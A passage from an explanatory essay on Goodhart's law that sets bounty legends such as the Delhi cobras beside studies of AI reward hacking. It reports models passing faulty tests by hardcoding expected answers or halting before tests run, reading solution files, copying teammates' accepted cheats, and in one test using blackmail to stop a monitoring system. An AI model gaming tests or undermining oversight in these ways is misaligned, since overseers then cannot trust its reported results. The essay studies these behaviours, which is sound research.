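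The AISafety.info page is more careful with the nail story, which it puts in a footnote and calls "possibly fictional". It cites clickbait, teaching to the test, and IBM's former practice of paying programmers by the line of code as evidence that Goodhart's law operates "all over the place". It also says that if developers train a model to be honest by rewarding answers that a supervisor believes, the model may learn to say what the supervisor thinks is true, even when the supervisor is wrong.

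Some of the newest explanations start with examples from AI. *Goodhart's Law and AI* (2026), from TDWI, a training organisation for data professionals, uses chatbots that flatter their users and models that do well on benchmarks because they have trained on similar questions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes a drone that earns its reward for coverage by hovering near users while its battery runs dangerously low. The summary of Rogero's September 2026 report contains no parable. These works are too few to establish a trend, but writers have more AI examples to choose from than they did in 2010.

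### The shoe factory on LessWrong

LessWrong's page on Goodhart's law, last edited on 14 July 2026, still includes the story of a Soviet factory that makes tiny shoes to raise its output figures. It gives no source for the story. Small changes in wording have made the story sound more like evidence. An early version of *Goodhart's Law* used the words "consider the Soviet story", while later versions say that the story *demonstrates* one form of the law.

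The sentence about AI has changed too. An older copy of *Goodhart's Law* on the Alignment Forum, a related site for researchers, says it would be dangerous to have a powerful AI optimise a proxy, because the proxy will break down. The current page says Goodhart's law "predicts" the breakdown. The older copy also made this prediction, but it is now the main point of the sentence.

The Effective Altruism Forum's page *Goodhart's Law*, last edited in October 2022, adapts its definition from LessWrong's but uses a different example. In it, a university promotes researchers based on how many papers they publish, so they split one paper into three. The page presents the example as hypothetical, so it needs no source.

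| Work | Story | Source or warning | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong post, 2010 | Nails | None | Illustration; evidence that the failure is common |
| Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018 | Cobras | Calls the story "supposed" | Illustration, and the name of a category |
| Worley, 2019 | Rats and cobras | Cites Vann and Siebert | Evidence leading to a prediction |
| *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, 2023 | Cobras | Calls it an anecdote | Illustration leading to a prediction |
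| *Reinforcement Learning*, 2024 | Cobras | Calls it a parable | Illustration |
| Synthesis AI, 2025 | Cobras and rats | Doubts the cobras | Illustration |
| LessWrong page, edited 2026 | Shoes | None | Illustration beside a prediction |
| AI Safety Book, undated | Rats | None in the answer | Illustration |
| *What is Goodhart's law?*, undated | Nails | "Possibly fictional" | Illustration, in a footnote |

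### Stories written for AI models to read

The cobra story presumably appears many times in language models' training data, which includes huge amounts of text from the web. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, September 2026) describes an experiment in which one AI wrote training documents for another. The paper's sample document includes a short history of people gaming targets.

The experiment was about emergent misalignment, a side effect of reward hacking. A model that learns to cheat on its training tasks can begin to behave badly elsewhere, for example by helping malicious users or undermining human oversight. One remedy, inoculation prompting, is to tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this case. The model still cheats, but the bad behaviour doesn't spread. Jose and Stastny wanted to know whether documents could have the same effect in advance, so that it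 would last through later training the developer didn't control.

With help from Claude Opus 4.6, they invented a world in which people had come to see reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws in a model's instructions. Claude Haiku 4.5 then wrote about 56,000 documents set in that world, totaling some 200 million tokens (short pieces of text). The sample document is an imaginary *Scientific American* article from April 2035. It opens with the racing boat and then turns to "The Long Prehistory of Specification Gaming", which starts with Goodhart in 1975. Next come British hospitals that kept patients waiting in ambulances to meet a four-hour target, and teachers in Atlanta who altered their pupils' test answers.

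The article uses this history to argue that every specification has gaps that somebody will find, so it is better to have an AI that finds them openly. It then cites a Berkeley researcher, a Cambridge monograph and a RAND study, all invented, in the same confident tone as the real cases. It also dates the real hospital target to the late 1990s, although the government announced it in 2000.

Jose and Stastny trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an older model from Meta, on an equal mix of these documents and ordinary text. They then gave it 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so it could pass only by cheating. For instance, it could stop the program before the tests ran or copy the expected answers into its code. Afterwards they tested it for misbehaviour in other settings, such as framing a colleague for breaking the law.

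The documents seemed to work at first, because the model spoke well of reward hacking, defended it in debates, and approved of its own cheating. But after learning to cheat, it behaved worse than models that had never seen the documents. Its overall misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across four training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs without the documents. Models that received the inoculation prompt instead scored about the same as models that had never cheated.

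Part of the difference existed before the models learned to cheat. The documents alone raised the model's score from about 0 to 0.9 on a test in which it could use blackmail to stop a new monitoring system, and Jose and Stastny aren't sure why. Excluding that test, learning to cheat raised the average score from 0.298 to 0.432 in the model that had read the documents, and from 0.265 to 0.298 in the one that hadn't.

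A second set of about 19,000 documents, which described cheating models as consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, had the intended effect. After a model trained on these documents learned to cheat, it gave consequentialist answers to ethical questions much more often. Learning to cheat without the documents had not caused this change. Jose and Stastny conclude that such documents can create a new association but do not easily override an old one, such as the link between cheating and bad character that a model has presumably picked up from its earlier training.

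They tested only one model and one set of tasks, and 200 million tokens is a small fraction of the hundreds of billions or trillions in a model's original training. They also tested the documents together, so nobody can tell from the results what difference the material on Goodhart, the hospitals and the Atlanta teachers made.

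## What the cases share and what they show about AI

None of the documented cases matches the cobra story in every respect. In the table below, "records" includes later measurements as well as documents from the time, and "terms" means the chance to cheat follows from the rules of the scheme. The Soviet factories and Amazon used a target or a ranking instead of a bounty.

| Case | Officials offered a reward | People could game it | People did game it | Officials noticed and withdrew it | The problem ended up worse |
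|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delhi cobras | Retellings, but likely | Retellings | Retellings | Retellings | Retellings |
| Snakes elsewhere in British India | Records | Records | Breeding alleged | Alleged once; contradicted for Madras | Retellings |
| Hanoi rats | Records | Terms | Records, going by Vann | They noticed; the ending is unclear | Retellings |
| Fort Benning pigs | Records | Terms | Alleged | No evidence | Records, but cause uncertain |
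| Louisiana nutria | Records | Terms, with difficulty | No evidence | Contradicted | Contradicted |
| HFC-23 plants under the CDM | Records | Records | Very likely, from plant data | Records | Disputed |
| Russian waste-gas plants | Records | Records | Very likely, from plant data | No evidence | Records |
| Soviet nails | Alleged | Terms | Alleged | Alleged | Shortage of large nails alleged |
| Soviet chandeliers and armchairs | Records | Terms | Records | They noticed; no evidence of withdrawal | Waste, but nothing worse |
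| Amazon's AI leaderboard | Records | Records | Records | Records, but reasons disputed | Extra cost alleged |

The first column is the best documented and the last is the worst. No case has good evidence for all five claims. Records show a problem growing in only two cases, Fort Benning and the Russian plants. The weather and the acorns may explain the extra pigs at Fort Benning, and there is no evidence that officials noticed the problem at the Russian plants and stopped the payments.

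### A leaderboard at Amazon

The newest case in the table involves AI tools, but the people using them did the cheating. In 2026 Amazon began ranking employees by how many tokens they used in AI tools, according to The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*. It also wanted more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week. Some employees responded by giving AI agents pointless tasks. Amazon had told employees that their rank would not count in performance reviews, but several thought their managers were watching it anyway, according to *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026), a Fortune article based on Financial Times reporting.

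The evidence that people cheated is unusually direct. In 404 Media's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard after employees cheated*, employees admit to it, and one says they did it after managers told them they weren't using AI enough. These employees are anonymous, but they were describing their own behaviour within weeks of it, whereas nobody has found a similar account from a cobra breeder.

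Amazon's reasons for closing the leaderboard are less clear. The company said that the ranking had achieved its aim of encouraging people to use AI. But heise online's *Too much tokenmaxxing?* reports, again citing the Financial Times, that senior vice president Dave Treadwell told employees the padding had cost the company money. Amazon also said that a group of employees had created the dashboard, so it may not have been company policy (Mediaweek, *Amazon scraps AI leaderboard after workers caught cheating*). In October, Amazon admitted that its AI metrics were flawed but said they still counted (Tilo, 2026, *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count*).

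A token count can't distinguish padding from hard work. On a similar leaderboard at Meta, about 85,000 employees used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, an average of more than 23 million per person per day. Some of that seemingly absurd total may have gone to useful work. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, said that his best engineer was spending the equivalent of a salary on tokens and had become five to ten times more productive.

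### Four ways for a measure to go wrong

People often tell these stories as if they were all about the same mistake, but they involve four different ones.

In the Delhi story, people produce more of the harm to be paid for removing it. The Russian plants actually did this with waste gas. The essay *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* includes a similar case in its list of badly chosen rewards, a bicycle-riding program from 1998. The program got a reward for moving closer to a goal and no penalty for moving away, so it learned to ride in loops around the goal. If a loop takes the bicycle from 30 metres away to 10 and back again, the program is rewarded for 20 metres of progress on every lap.

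In Hanoi, people who cut off a rat's tail and let the rat go were faking evidence of a kill. The essay also describes a simulated robot arm that was rewarded by a second program, which predicted how people would judge the arm's performance. The arm learned to hold its hand between the camera and the target, so that it only appeared to have reached the target.

The manager in the nail story meets his target with real nails that are no use to anyone. Amazon's employees used real tokens in the same way, and one football-playing robot earned its reward for touching the ball by vibrating against it as fast as it could.

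Finally, even if nobody cheats, a statistical relationship can break down once someone relies on it for control, as the link between M3 and spending did in Britain after 1971.

The cases also need different remedies. Requiring whole carcasses doesn't stop people from farming rats for the bounty. Limiting payments restrains rat farmers, but it doesn't make a nail factory produce the right sizes. Fraud inspections would have done little for the Bank of England, because there was little fraud to find.

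A bounty can also have side effects when everyone is honest. At a farm in Madras, people killed snakes, squirrels and rats for rewards, and a newspaper reported in 1875 that the number of birds had greatly increased. The Friends of Snakes Society notes that the superintendent was pleased, but it suspects that the killing had upset the local food chain.

### Garrabrant's four kinds

Garrabrant divides the subject differently, into four kinds of Goodhart failure. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, a regulator has a goal, G, but can see only a measure, M, and accepts whatever scores above a threshold on M.

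Regressional failure comes from noise. Suppose M is G plus a random error, and G and the error follow bell curves with the same spread. Something that scores 3 points above average on M will typically be only 1.5 points above average on G, because luck accounts for half of the difference. Manheim and Garrabrant say that no inexact measure can avoid this. A central bank that chooses the measure of money with the best past fit is exposed to it.

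In an extremal failure, selection pushes M into a range where its usual relationship with G no longer holds. Their example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. Its readings may predict damage well on ordinary days but badly in a hurricane.

A causal failure happens when the regulator's own action breaks the link. A company that uses a map of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills may put so many in one place that they slow the wind and make a previously correct map wrong. The British monetary case was mostly a causal failure, because the Bank of England's reform removed the cartel that had kept the old relationship steady.

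In the fourth kind, adversarial, someone with different goals breaks the link. Cobra farms, rat tails and useless nails all belong here, although they work in different ways. The term describes who causes the failure, while the other three describe how it happens. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that an adversary can bring about any of those three.

Nearly all the popular stories are about cheating, because a story about noise has no villain and makes a poor anecdote. Someone who learns about AI failures from these stories will look for a cheat, but regressional, extremal and causal failures may not involve one.

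### Gaming without anyone who means to

The breeders in the Delhi story know that the officials want fewer cobras, and they make money by ignoring that purpose. Training can produce the same kind of behaviour in a program that understands nothing.

Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a programming task, and 99 are honest while one happens to be a cheat. Honest attempts pass the tests half the time, and the cheat always passes. The developers keep the attempts that pass and train the model to imitate them. Each round doubles the ratio of cheats to honest attempts, from 1:99 to 2:99, 4:99 and so on. After seven rounds the ratio is 128:99, so 56% of attempts are cheats, and after ten rounds 91% are. These numbers are invented, and real training is more complicated. No step requires the model to know what the developers wanted or to prefer something else.

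John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, make this point about a much wider range of systems. They argue that pressure on a proxy arises whenever the proxy determines who or what gets rewarded or selected and there are ways to raise it that don't serve the goal, even if nobody intends to game it. One of their examples is addiction. The brain uses dopamine as a rough signal of how valuable an action is, so a drug that raises dopamine directly will strengthen the connections behind drug-taking without any plan to deceive.

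They also say that such pressure doesn't always lead to failure, because other forces may hold it back. But they open with the Hanoi rat bounty and end that story with people releasing their rats into the city, which Vann does not mention in his interviews.

The analogy with people works better for recent language models than for a program that steers a bicycle. In METR's tests, o3 could identify one of its own plans as contrary to the user's intention, just as the cobra breeders knew what the officials wanted, though unlike the breeders, o3 had nothing to gain.

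People and AI systems also differ in where their goals come from. The villager wanted to feed a family before the bounty existed. A simple program has no such earlier goal, and a language model starts this stage of training mostly with habits learned from human writing. When developers reward its results, they are also shaping its goals.

The release of the snakes has no obvious counterpart in AI training. In the story, breeders let their cobras go because the payments stop, so cancelling the bounty makes the problem worse. When developers stop rewarding a cheat, the model may still cheat, and the habit may have spread to other behaviour, but that damage came from giving the reward, not from removing it. Unlike the officials in Delhi, developers can also go back to an earlier copy or train the model further.

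### Measuring reward hacking directly

Two studies from 2026 measure how often AI models cheat when they have the chance. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted opportunities to cheat in computer files that models could access while playing 21 text games. In single-player games, a model could find a file with the solution or, in some cases, exploit a bug in the rules, such as one that let a larger disc sit on a smaller one in the puzzle Tower of Hanoi. In two-player games, the model could read its opponent's private instructions or add to them. The software recorded each hack automatically, so nobody had to judge whether a model had cheated.

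Twelve models each played every game in five series of three. On average, they used a planted hack in 17.2% of series, but the rate depended heavily on the type of hack, at 34.8% for the bugs and 3.8% for tampering with the opponent's instructions. Model averages ranged from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast.

In smaller experiments, Roth and colleagues found that five models generally hacked more as the games got harder. Telling them not to hack reduced the rate but not to zero. Threatening to replace a model that lost made little difference, though the Claude and Gemini models hacked less when threatened.

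It is harder to say how many of these hacks were deliberate. The instructions in the main test didn't forbid the models from opening other files, and reading the solution file was enough to count as a hack. Roth and colleagues acknowledge that some models may have been looking around, but point out that some wrote about breaking the rules before doing so, and that a model that had hacked once almost always did it again. The written reasoning is fairly good evidence of intent, but the repetition is weaker evidence, since a model that simply continues the pattern of its earlier moves would also repeat itself.

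The rules were clearer in the second study. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents, counting each working session as an agent. Every agent got a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade writing code to suit particular tests, and told agents that couldn't finish honestly to stop and explain why. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, usually by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

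Vaid then varied what the agents saw before they submitted their work. These results are for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model in most of the experiments:

| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only the task | 7% |
| A sentence saying that code which passes the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
| One teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 96% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
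| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
| An accepted cheat, with a warning from an honest teammate | 82% |
| The same cheat without a label, with the same warning | 20% |

The rows come from different experiments, so small differences between them mean little, but the second row is important. Vaid emphasises that agents that rarely cheated alone cheated almost every time after seeing an accepted cheat. For this model, a single sentence about how acceptance worked accounted for a large part of that change. The teammate's example mattered more for GPT-4.1, where one accepted cheat raised the rate from 9% to 86%.

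Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. With an accepted cheat in front of it, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

Vaid also placed agents in networks of 256, where each could see the work of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. When the honest agents stayed silent, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds. When they posted warnings, it ended at 12%. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. Cheating sometimes carried over to new problems. In a separate experiment, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. In the large networks, however, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

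Nobody would have expected these results from the cobra story, which is about self-interest. Vaid's agents had no money or other reward to gain. Vaid explains the results with an idea from social psychology, that people are more likely to break a rule when they see others break it with approval. Vaid also considers that the record may simply have shown the agents a method that worked, which would explain why many copied even a rejected cheat. Developers who thought only about incentives might reject every cheat but leave it in the shared record for the next agent to read.

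Experiments like these have the advantage that they can be rerun with one condition changed, which is impossible for a historical bounty such as Hanoi's. Vaid could give the same model the same problem with one line changed and count what happened.

### Does it matter if a story is false?

AI has a legend like the Delhi one. The US Army supposedly trained a neural network to spot tanks in photographs, and it seemed to work perfectly until someone realised that all the photographs with tanks had been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects versions that differ on the weather, the decade and whose tanks they were, and concludes that the story probably grew out of a question someone asked at a conference in the 1960s.

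Fraser (1998) tells the cobra story and adds that it "might be apocryphal, but it doesn't really matter", because it illustrates the problem perfectly. That is right as long as the speaker uses the story as an illustration and doesn't present it as history. A listener can work out why paying for dead snakes might encourage people to breed them, and that reasoning holds even if Delhi never had a bounty.

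The essay on the tank story disagrees, arguing that a myth can't tell people how common or serious a problem is, and that researchers trying to fix it need real cases to test their methods on. It also warns that amusing stories make AI failures seem easy to spot. That objection applies to the cobra story too, since the officials eventually find out about the breeding. But a funny story can be just as misleading in this way when it is true, like the one about the boat going round in circles.

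One well-documented case, such as the Russian plants, is enough to show that a reward can lead people to produce more of the harm. But even a hundred true stories may be useless for showing that this happens often. If governments had run 1,000 bounties and 20 had backfired, writers who collect backfires would find those 20. If 500 had backfired, a book of the best 20 would look the same. To estimate the rate, researchers need to choose cases without knowing how they turned out, such as every bounty in one country over ten years.

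John and colleagues list about two dozen kinds of proxy failure, including the cobra effect, for which they cite Siebert's book. Their argument depends mainly on the two conditions, so removing the cobra effect would hardly weaken it. But they chose their examples because a proxy had failed, so we can't tell from the list how often proxies work. The table at the start of this section has much the same bias, with the Louisiana nutria programme as the main exception.

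The experiments on AI have some of the same problem. Roth and colleagues planted the hacks themselves, and Vaid's agents could not pass every test honestly. Their rates therefore show how models respond to temptation rather than how often they cheat in ordinary work. Roth and colleagues cite a METR result that is closer to ordinary work, in which o3 hacked 30% of its runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks built to measure ability. But that figure covers only one model from 2025.

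A doubtful story can still give someone a name for a mistake they have just made. Thomas Dietterich, whom the tank essay quotes, worked on a system to recognise 54 kinds of insect. Student assistants photographed the specimens in alcohol, one kind at a time, and different bubbles formed on different days. The system did surprisingly well, but a map of the image areas it was using showed that it relied on the bubbles. Dietterich was embarrassed to have made "the oldest mistake in the book (even if it was apocryphal)".
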